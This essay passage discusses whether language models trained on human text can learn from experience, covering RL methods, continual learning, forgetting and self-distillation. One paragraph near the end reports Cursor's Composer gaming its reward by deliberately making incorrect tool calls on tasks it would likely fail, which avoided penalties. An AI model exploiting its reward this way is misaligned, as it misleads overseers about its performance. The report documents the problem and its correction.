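Both methods use ordinary text to check the model's predictions, so RL no longer depends on problems with stored answers. The model can reason in ways no author wrote down, which removes one limit of plain imitation. But it is still rewarded for predicting what a person wrote, including the person's mistakes, so Sutton's main objection still applies in full. Both methods also require a lot of compute. Writing 100 tokens of reasoning before each of the 15.1 trillion tokens in the K2 Team's pretraining would mean generating about 1.5 quadrillion tokens.

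PreRL sounds similar but starts from finished Qwen3 models. In *From P(y|x) to P(y)*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model answer a question and checked the answer as usual, but removed the question from the update, so training changed how likely the model was to write that reasoning in general. Rewarding correct answers this way made the model worse. Penalising only wrong answers worked well for a short time. After 20 steps, the model changed approach about 15 times as often and reflected on its work 6.5 times as often, although its answers eventually became too long.

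The full method therefore begins with these penalties and then switches to GRPO. On six mathematics test sets, it averaged 57.5% with Qwen3-4B, compared with 55.8% for GRPO alone, and 58.5% with Qwen3-8B, compared with 57.0%. A variant of GRPO reached 57.0% on the smaller model, so the full method beat the best alternative there by only half a point. Tan and colleagues got this gain by suppressing the model's mistakes, without showing it any new examples of reflection. That was enough to bring out habits the model already had, most of which presumably came from text.

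### A model that has read nothing after 1900

None of these experiments tests whether a model can go beyond human concepts. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel described a test that would. Restating Sutton's case, he said that a language model trained on the data of 1900 could not come up with relativity, because such models rely on concepts people have already formed.

The year is well chosen because important evidence against the old physics was already in print. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. A model trained on that literature could make a start without a laboratory, but it would have to give up an assumption that nearly all of the literature took for granted. Sutton doubts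 that an imitator can do this.

Models with such a cutoff now exist. In December 2025, researchers in Zurich and Cologne announced Ranke-4B, a family of 4-billion-parameter models trained from scratch on 80 billion tokens of old text, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. They are meant to let historians question a model that has no information about later events, not to make discoveries. The 1913 version's training text could include special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905, so only general relativity, from 1915, would be new to it.

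If a model of this size failed, we would learn almost nothing about human concepts. Its training text is about half a percent of what the K2 Team used for pretraining. Bansal and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter model, trained on a similar amount of more mathematical text, still had trouble with competition problems. A convincing test would need a much stronger model, and there may not be enough text from before 1900 to train one in the usual way. Developers could add synthetic text, but only from a model with the same cutoff. They would also have to remove modern prefaces and catalogue notes from scanned books, and make sure the people who set the RL problems didn't give away the answer.

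The test would also need more than one model. If a model trained only by imitation failed, that would just confirm the case for adding experience, which Patel accepts. Stronger evidence would be a model trained on old text that still used the ether theory after a great deal of RL on the physics problems of its time. Even then, Sutton's argument would hold only if a learner that started without the text did better.

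The proofs of late 2026 show that training on human text does not limit a model to theorems people have already proved. But mathematicians had already stated the Riemann hypothesis and the invariant subspace problem, whereas relativity required someone to see that the usual question, how fast the Earth moves through the ether, was the wrong one.

### Whether researchers get stuck

The claim about researchers would be right if a method that used no human data did better for the same money and large laboratories still kept using human data. In language and general programming, no such method exists yet, so laboratories have not had a better one to adopt. Outsiders can instead observe how readily laboratories change the balance between imitation and experience.

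Some AI labs have quickly shifted computing toward reinforcement learning (RL). During 2025, DeepSeek roughly doubled its post-training computing relative to pretraining, and xAI said it had brought RL up to the scale of pretraining. Shifts this large suggest that researchers were not attached to imitation for its own sake.

But all of this RL starts from a pretrained model, and Sutton objects to that starting point. More RL may even lead developers to use more human text, if Reiner Pope's estimate is right. People also still choose most of the tasks. The shift in spending is therefore good evidence that laboratories will adopt learning from experience, but only weak evidence that they would give up human data if it began to hold them back.

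Individual researchers have moved both away from human data and back toward it. Silver stopped using human games while he was at DeepMind, but had to leave to get a whole laboratory for learning without human data. That fits Sutton's view of large companies, although Silver was able to raise money for the alternative. Hafner and Lillicrap had already shown that they could work without human data, but had a reason to return to it with Dreamer 4.

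The way companies divide the work provides clearer evidence of a milder kind of lock-in. Kang and colleagues, most of whom were at Meta, write that separate teams often handle SFT and RL, and that each tries to improve its own scores. The SFT team may therefore hand over a model that scores well but leaves little for RL to improve. If the final model disappoints, neither team can easily tell which stage was at fault, and repeating the whole process to find out costs too much. SFT does hold back RL in this case, but because of how the teams measure success, which they could change by choosing models on pass@64.

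## Whether a language model can keep learning after release

Nearly all the evidence for combining imitation with experience comes from training that ended before the public used the model. R1-Zero practised on problems that its developers had collected, and even AlphaProof, which kept training while it worked on an olympiad problem, had a perfect checker. Sutton uses "experience" to mean what happens to an agent in its ordinary life. Learning after release is the hardest point for Patel's side, because a developer can add any amount of RLVR to a pretrained model and still release one that learns nothing lasting from its users. Javed says in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* that this is the only point of big disagreement.

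### Learning in the context and learning in the weights

A released model can learn something during a conversation without any change to its weights. If a user explains that invoices go out in euros, the explanation becomes part of the text the model is continuing and can affect its later answers. Researchers call this in-context learning, and the text a model can take into account at once is its context window. One explanation is often enough, but its effect disappears when it leaves the context window. Changing the weights makes the learning last, but this usually takes many examples because each training step changes them only slightly.

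In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, from June 2026, Patel compares how much a model stores in its context and in its weights. Llama 3 70B stores 320 kilobytes of working data for each token in its context, so a context of a million tokens would take up about 320 gigabytes, more than twice as much as the weights. The weights hold an average of only 0.075 bits for each of the 15 trillion tokens the model trained on, about 35 million times less than the context stores per token. Newer designs store less per token, but Patel doesn't think a model can keep adding to its context as it learns from more and more users. He also thinks that people generalise well partly because they compress what they learn.

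Javed would let a model keep some knowledge in its context, but not all of it. He describes people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and at first can't walk, but learn to again over two or three years by watching their feet. Their brains revise something that had been true for decades, and Javed wants a machine to be able to do the same.

### Tasks that nobody can repeat

Patel asks why AI agents have improved much more slowly at operating a computer through its screen than at coding or mathematics, even though a program can easily check whether an agent has ordered the right item or submitted a tax return. He suggests several reasons, including a shortage of good visual training data. The reason he considers underrated is that a task has to be "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning that developers can run many attempts in parallel from the same starting point.

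A thousand agents can each work on an identical copy of a software project, but they can't all go through the same checkout on Amazon, because the company would detect and block them. Developers can build copies of popular websites and applications, but this takes a lot of work. Patel expects AI programmers to do this work instead, so he thinks agents may soon learn to use computers well.

No such remedy exists for starting a business, arguing a court case or helping a candidate win an election. The attempt has to happen in the real world, the result may take years, and nobody can rerun the election many times to find out which speech affected the outcome.

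GRPO can't learn from a single attempt, because the group's average then equals that attempt's reward and the advantage is zero whether the lawyer wins or loses. Not all RL has this limit. Temporal-difference learning compares successive predictions within one attempt, so it doesn't need a second attempt under the same conditions. PPO's additional network does something similar for language models, though it has to learn its estimates from many attempts. Patel's argument therefore supports the kind of learning Sutton has worked on for decades.

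Developers discard most of the experience their models get. Patel estimates that 30–50% of a laboratory's computing goes to serving users, and none of that work improves the model. He thinks serving users also exposes the model to the most valuable information, such as how organisations operate and which mistakes the model tends to make in them. He compares current models to a brilliant graduate student who is given more and more case studies but is never allowed an internship.

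### How much data people and models need

Repetition matters so much because models learn little from each example. Patel estimates that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour, or 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. He calls this close to a million-fold difference, but that is true only at the top of the range. The K2 Team's model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, about 75,000 times the human figure. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Patel estimates that Waymo's and Tesla's driving systems use at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even counting the teenager's previous 16 years of physical experience.

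One objection is that evolution has already done the equivalent of pretraining for humans. Patel doubts that the genome could hold so much information, and argues that this would not explain why people learn new skills more efficiently afterwards. A pretrained model still needs vast amounts of data for each new skill, while an educated person doesn't need 100 teachers to learn another programming language.

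Another objection is that the count leaves out what people see, hear and feel. Patel estimates that including it would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. At 100 billion, the K2 Team's model would have had only about 150 times as much data as a person. Patel answers that blind and deaf people receive much less of this information and are just as intelligent. This is a good reply for sight and hearing separately, but it doesn't show that a person would be just as intelligent without both, or without touch and movement.

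Larger networks also need fewer examples. The human brain has about 100 trillion connections, while Patel puts leading models at roughly 5 trillion parameters. To estimate how much size could help, he uses the formula from DeepMind's Chinchilla research, which predicts loss from the number of parameters N and training tokens D:

loss = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

E, A and B are constants. When a developer divides computing optimally between N and D, the parameter term is about 0.82 times the data term. An infinitely large network would remove the parameter term, so the data term could be 1.82 times as large for the same loss. That would reduce the data needed by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, which Patel rounds to ten. A larger network alone therefore can't close a gap of thousands of times, at least with the training methods the formula describes.

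The comparison is still unfair to models in one respect, because much of a model's data covers subjects that a given person never studies. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a model may hold more raw knowledge than 100,000 people combined, though that figure isn't a measurement. The number of examples a trained model needs to learn one more thing is more relevant to learning on the job. It may need only one example in context, but it usually needs many more to learn the same thing in its weights.

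### The bet that the context will be enough

Patel describes the laboratories' main bet as the opposite of his own view. Training models on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments may make them good enough at solving problems to learn whatever a job requires within a session. Slow learning during training would then matter little, because a developer pays for it once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. New employees may take six months to become useful, but a context window might eventually hold six months of work.

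Patel thinks only experiments can show whether RLVR generalises that far, and he has doubts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told him that a model trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that skills from short tasks don't fully carry over to long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into it.

A model can also keep some of what it learns by writing notes for later sessions. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested this on 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank. The model's weights stayed fixed, but after each conversation it could store a short rule and search for it in later ones. It attempted every task four times. When a program told Mistral Large only whether it had succeeded, its average success rate was 1.6 times that of a version that could search the bank's policies but kept no notes.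 When the model also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure, the ratio was 2.6. With these corrections, the success rate of Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, rose from 24.8% to 39.7%.

These results show that useful learning after release doesn't always require new weights. But each model attempted the same tasks again, so a correction from the first attempt could contain the answer to the second. Tablan and colleagues also work for a company that makes memory software. The tasks suit notes particularly well, since a rule about when to waive a fee fits in a sentence. Patel thinks skills are different, and compares learning by notes to teaching the saxophone through a series of students who each try it once and then write advice for the next.

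### Forgetting and the loss of plasticity

Updating a model's weights after release can improve one answer but spoil others, because the same weights serve many purposes. Researchers call severe cases catastrophic forgetting. Pretraining mostly avoids this problem because each batch mixes many subjects, and the next batches repair most of the damage. After release, a model might train only on one company's tax records for a week, with no examples of French or chemistry to correct the changes.

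IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* divides the usual remedies for forgetting into three groups: repeating old examples, limiting changes to important weights, and adding new parts to the network. It also describes Google's Nested Learning, in which some parts of a network change quickly and others slowly. Google's prototype, Hope, predicted text better than a standard network, but Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, says the results don't solve forgetting.

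A network can also lose the ability to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues demonstrated this in *Nature* in 2024. They trained networks on long series of tasks, such as telling one pair of image categories apart and then another. With standard methods, the networks gradually got worse at learning new tasks, until they did no better than a shallow network. Networks start with random weights, which give them varied features to build on, and Sutton says training gradually uses up this variety.

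Continual backpropagation trains a network in the usual way but keeps replacing a small share of its least useful units with new, random ones. This kept the networks able to learn. Catastrophic forgetting is a separate problem, in which a network loses what it has already learned.

Sutton told Sequoia Capital that forgetting is also "totally curable". He would give every weight its own step size, which determines how far it moves in response to each example, and have the network learn these step sizes too. Most weights would barely move, so a new example would change only the few weights that need changing. He hopes to combine this with continual backpropagation within a couple of years, but he cited no large language model that already learns this way.

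Javed thinks the new algorithms could work for language models, but only if a model uses them from the beginning, so that it learns how to learn while it acquires its first knowledge. If he is right, developers would have to pretrain again instead of adding the algorithms to an existing model, but they could still use human text.

### Why practice causes less forgetting than copying

For existing models, the choice of training data already makes a large difference. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, some by SFT and others by GRPO without a KL penalty. RL improved the new skill and hardly changed scores on unrelated tests. SFT also improved the new skill but weakened older ones, especially when the new skill was mathematics. A robot-control model showed the same pattern.

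Shenfeld and colleagues explain the difference by how far training moves the model's probabilities. In one of their tasks, a network sees a handwritten digit and must answer with any even digit if it is even, or any odd digit if it is odd. Suppose it sees a 4 and initially answers "4" 60% of the time, "6" 20%, "8" 10%, and odd digits the remaining 10%. RL rewards every even answer, so the network can succeed just by dropping the odd ones. The nearest policy that is always right has a KL divergence from the original of −log 0.9, or 0.11. If SFT uses examples in which the answer is always "8", the policy that matches them is also always right, but its divergence is −log 0.1, or 2.30, which is over 20 times as large.

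The KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the digit task and 71% in the language models. Other measures, such as how much the weights changed, predicted forgetting much less well.

Two more experiments show that the reward isn't what protects old knowledge. Training only on the model's own correct answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. In the digit task, SFT on answers chosen to stay as close as possible to the original network caused even less forgetting than RL. Imitation is therefore safe when the examples resemble what the model might have produced anyway, but that is little help if the model has to learn something it would never have produced. Shenfeld and colleagues don't know why a larger KL divergence damages old skills, and they didn't test the largest models.

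### How a model can teach itself from a demonstration

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses in-context learning to get new information into a model's weights. Its method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), is a form of on-policy distillation in which the student and the teacher are copies of the same model. Both receive the same prompt, but the teacher also receives a demonstration of a good answer. For each token the student generates, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

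The student never sees the demonstration, so what it learns has to go into its weights. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's recent ones. Shenfeld and colleagues show that the method is equivalent to RL with this reward for each token:

reward = log p(token, with the demonstration) − log p(token, without it)

Suppose that the demonstration contains an invoice in euros. Before training, the student gives "dollars" a probability of 0.8 and "euros" 0.1, while the teacher gives them 0.05 and 0.9. If the student writes "dollars", the reward is log(0.05 / 0.8), or −2.77. If it writes "euros", the reward is log(0.9 / 0.1), or +2.20. A word such as "the", which both consider equally likely, gets zero. The correction therefore falls on the words the demonstration affects. (In practice, the researchers got the best results from a version of the loss that measures the KL divergence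 in the other direction.)

SDFT avoids two of the obstacles to learning on the job. It doesn't need a checker, because the demonstration replaces the reward, or repeated attempts from the same starting point, because the model can learn from a single answer. Patel suggests using a similar method after a long session, with a teacher that still has the whole session in its context.

In one test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to learn about natural disasters that had happened after its training data ended:

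| Training | Fully correct answers | Correct answers to indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Next-token training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| SFT on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| SDFT | 89% | 98% |
| No training, but the right article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |

The indirect questions required the model to use the new facts, for example to say which countries had needed humanitarian aid in 2025. Plain next-token training did very badly, which fits Patel's argument that a model shouldn't learn from a session by predicting every token in it. In another test, a model trained with SDFT learned three skills one after another and kept the earlier ones, whereas with SFT each skill declined as soon as training on the next one began.

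SDFT takes about four times as long as SFT, and some forgetting remains. SDFT also depends on how well the teacher uses the demonstration. On science questions, a model with 3 billion parameters did worse with SDFT than with SFT, while models with 7 and 14 billion did better by four and seven points. This is a strong argument for Patel's order of training. The teacher can learn from one demonstration only because pretraining on text gave it that ability, so a network without pretraining would have no such teacher.

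### Twenty facts, one after another

Later work is less encouraging about simple facts. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught 20 invented facts to Qwen3-4B, one at a time. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. After teaching the last fact, they asked the model questions about the first 19. Some questions required applying a fact, such as whether a Zorvathine container could hold liquid nitrogen.

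| How the model learned each fact | Correct answers about the first 19 |
|---|---|
| SFT on the same statement, repeated | 1% |
| Distillation from answers the teacher wrote | 13% |
| Distillation on the student's own answers | 27–31% |
| SFT on 24 varied examples | 46% |

Learning from its own answers again protected the model better than learning from the teacher's, but SFT on varied examples did better still. This doesn't directly contradict the other study, because O'Neill and colleagues used a smaller model and gave its teacher a single sentence instead of a full demonstration. Their test is still closer to how a model would learn after release, with facts arriving in sequence, and even with the best method the model lost more than half the answers after only 20 facts.

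How well the model remembered a fact depended mainly on how it learned later facts. It correctly answered 8–9% of questions about the original fact after learning ten later facts from repeated statements, and 44–48% after learning them from varied examples. How it had learned the original fact made no clear difference. Some forgetting may be a failure to use stored knowledge. When the model failed every question about a fact it had learned from repeated statements, the statement typically still kept 69% of the log-probability increase it had gained from training.

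A deployed model also has to work out what feedback means. If a user writes "too long", the complaint might apply to this email, every email or only emails to that client. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) treats this as a central problem, because a single reply can justify several changes under different conditions, or no lasting change. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) finds another weakness of self-distillation. It links failures in reasoning models to the suppression of forks, the points where a chain of reasoning could go more than one way.

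### Learning from consequences without a reward

SDFT needs a demonstration, and Sutton objects that ordinary life seldom provides one. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) proposes a way to learn more from the demonstrations available. An agent that only copies an expert never finds out what other actions would have led to, so this method has the agent try other actions in the situations the expert faced and record the results. The agent can then train to predict what each action leads to, or to explain why the expert's choice was better.

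Neither use requires a reward, and learning to predict results is close to what Sutton wants from a transition model. But the agent still begins with expert examples, and it does this training before it starts work.

Patel's more speculative idea, which he calls dreaming, is for a model to write its own simulations of a user's work, practise in them and update its weights. His precedent is EfficientZero, a program that plays dozens of imagined games for every step in the real one. After two hours with a new Atari game, it would probably beat a human beginner. Javed similarly wants agents to learn in simulators they make themselves. Both plans depend on accurate simulations, and an office is much harder to simulate than an Atari game.

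### Products that learn from their users

The clearest examples of updating a model's weights from live use come from the programming tool Cursor. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts or ignores it. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jain (2025) reports that the model handled over 400 million requests a day, and that releasing a new version and collecting data for the next update took 1.5 to 2 hours.

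A simplified version of the reward gives +0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by suggesting code only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. After training, it made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative to the previous model, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. Users saw fewer bad suggestions, which is useful, but the figures show that the model mainly learned when to withhold suggestions rather than how to write better code.

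Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle that can release a new version every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, updates the weights and tests the new version before release. In a comparison on live users, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied replies from users fell by 3.13%, and response delay fell by 10.3%.

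Learning from users also gave Composer new ways to exploit its reward. The developers had been discarding attempts in which it called a software tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make incorrect calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because discarded attempts were not penalized. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits. The developers noticed both problems and changed the reward, so people still had to supervise the learning.

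Coding products such as Cursor combine imitation learning and learning from experience more fully than most. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 started from the weights of Kimi 2.5, was pretrained further on code, and then learned by RL in a simulated version of Cursor. Feedback from users can also include something like a demonstration. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *What I learned this week*, Patel notes that a coding company can reward its model for producing the version of a change that a user finally accepted after many rounds of corrections.

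Javed accepts Cursor's Tab and Composer as examples of continual learning, but says they learn inefficiently. Both average feedback from many users into one shared model, whereas he wants to teach his own copy something specific. Large batches are hard to avoid at present because updating a whole model on one example damages what it already knows. Jackson and colleagues also say their reward is too noisy for small batches, and they are exploring model versions for particular organisations. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and renamed it Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

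Engram, a start-up whose founders spoke to Sequoia Capital in *Memory and Continual Learning*, wants to put the context of each user's work into a model's weights. *Infinite-Parameter LLMs* (Hernández-Lobato, 2026) proposes a small second network that would turn a conversation into temporary changes to a model's weights and revise them as the conversation continues, leaving the stored model unchanged. The paper also describes a test comparing this method with keeping the same information in the prompt.

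### Why companies still freeze their models

Companies would have a reason to keep weights fixed even with a perfect learning algorithm. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a released model is losing its certification, not the computing required. Safety reviews, test results and approvals apply to one exact set of weights, so an update can invalidate them. Goodhart makes a similar point and adds that a model that keeps learning could behave differently for different users. Cursor can test one shared model every five hours, but testing a separate model for each of a million customers would be much harder.

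Forecasts of when models will learn well on the job have varied. Amodei suggested in August 2025 that continual learning might be easier than it looks, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved in 2026, as Transformer reports. In December 2025, Patel wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that laboratories would probably release a first version in 2026, but that human-level learning might take another five to ten years. In late November 2026, Patel still said that models were less productive because they lacked learning abilities.

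His June essay describes what he expects by the end of 2027. A model would work with someone for a week, and if the person approved the result, training would transfer what the model had learned into its weights. Pretraining would make the model capable enough for RLVR, and RLVR would make it capable enough to do real work and learn from it. Most of the model's improvement would then come after release, as Sutton wants, though it would have started with human text.
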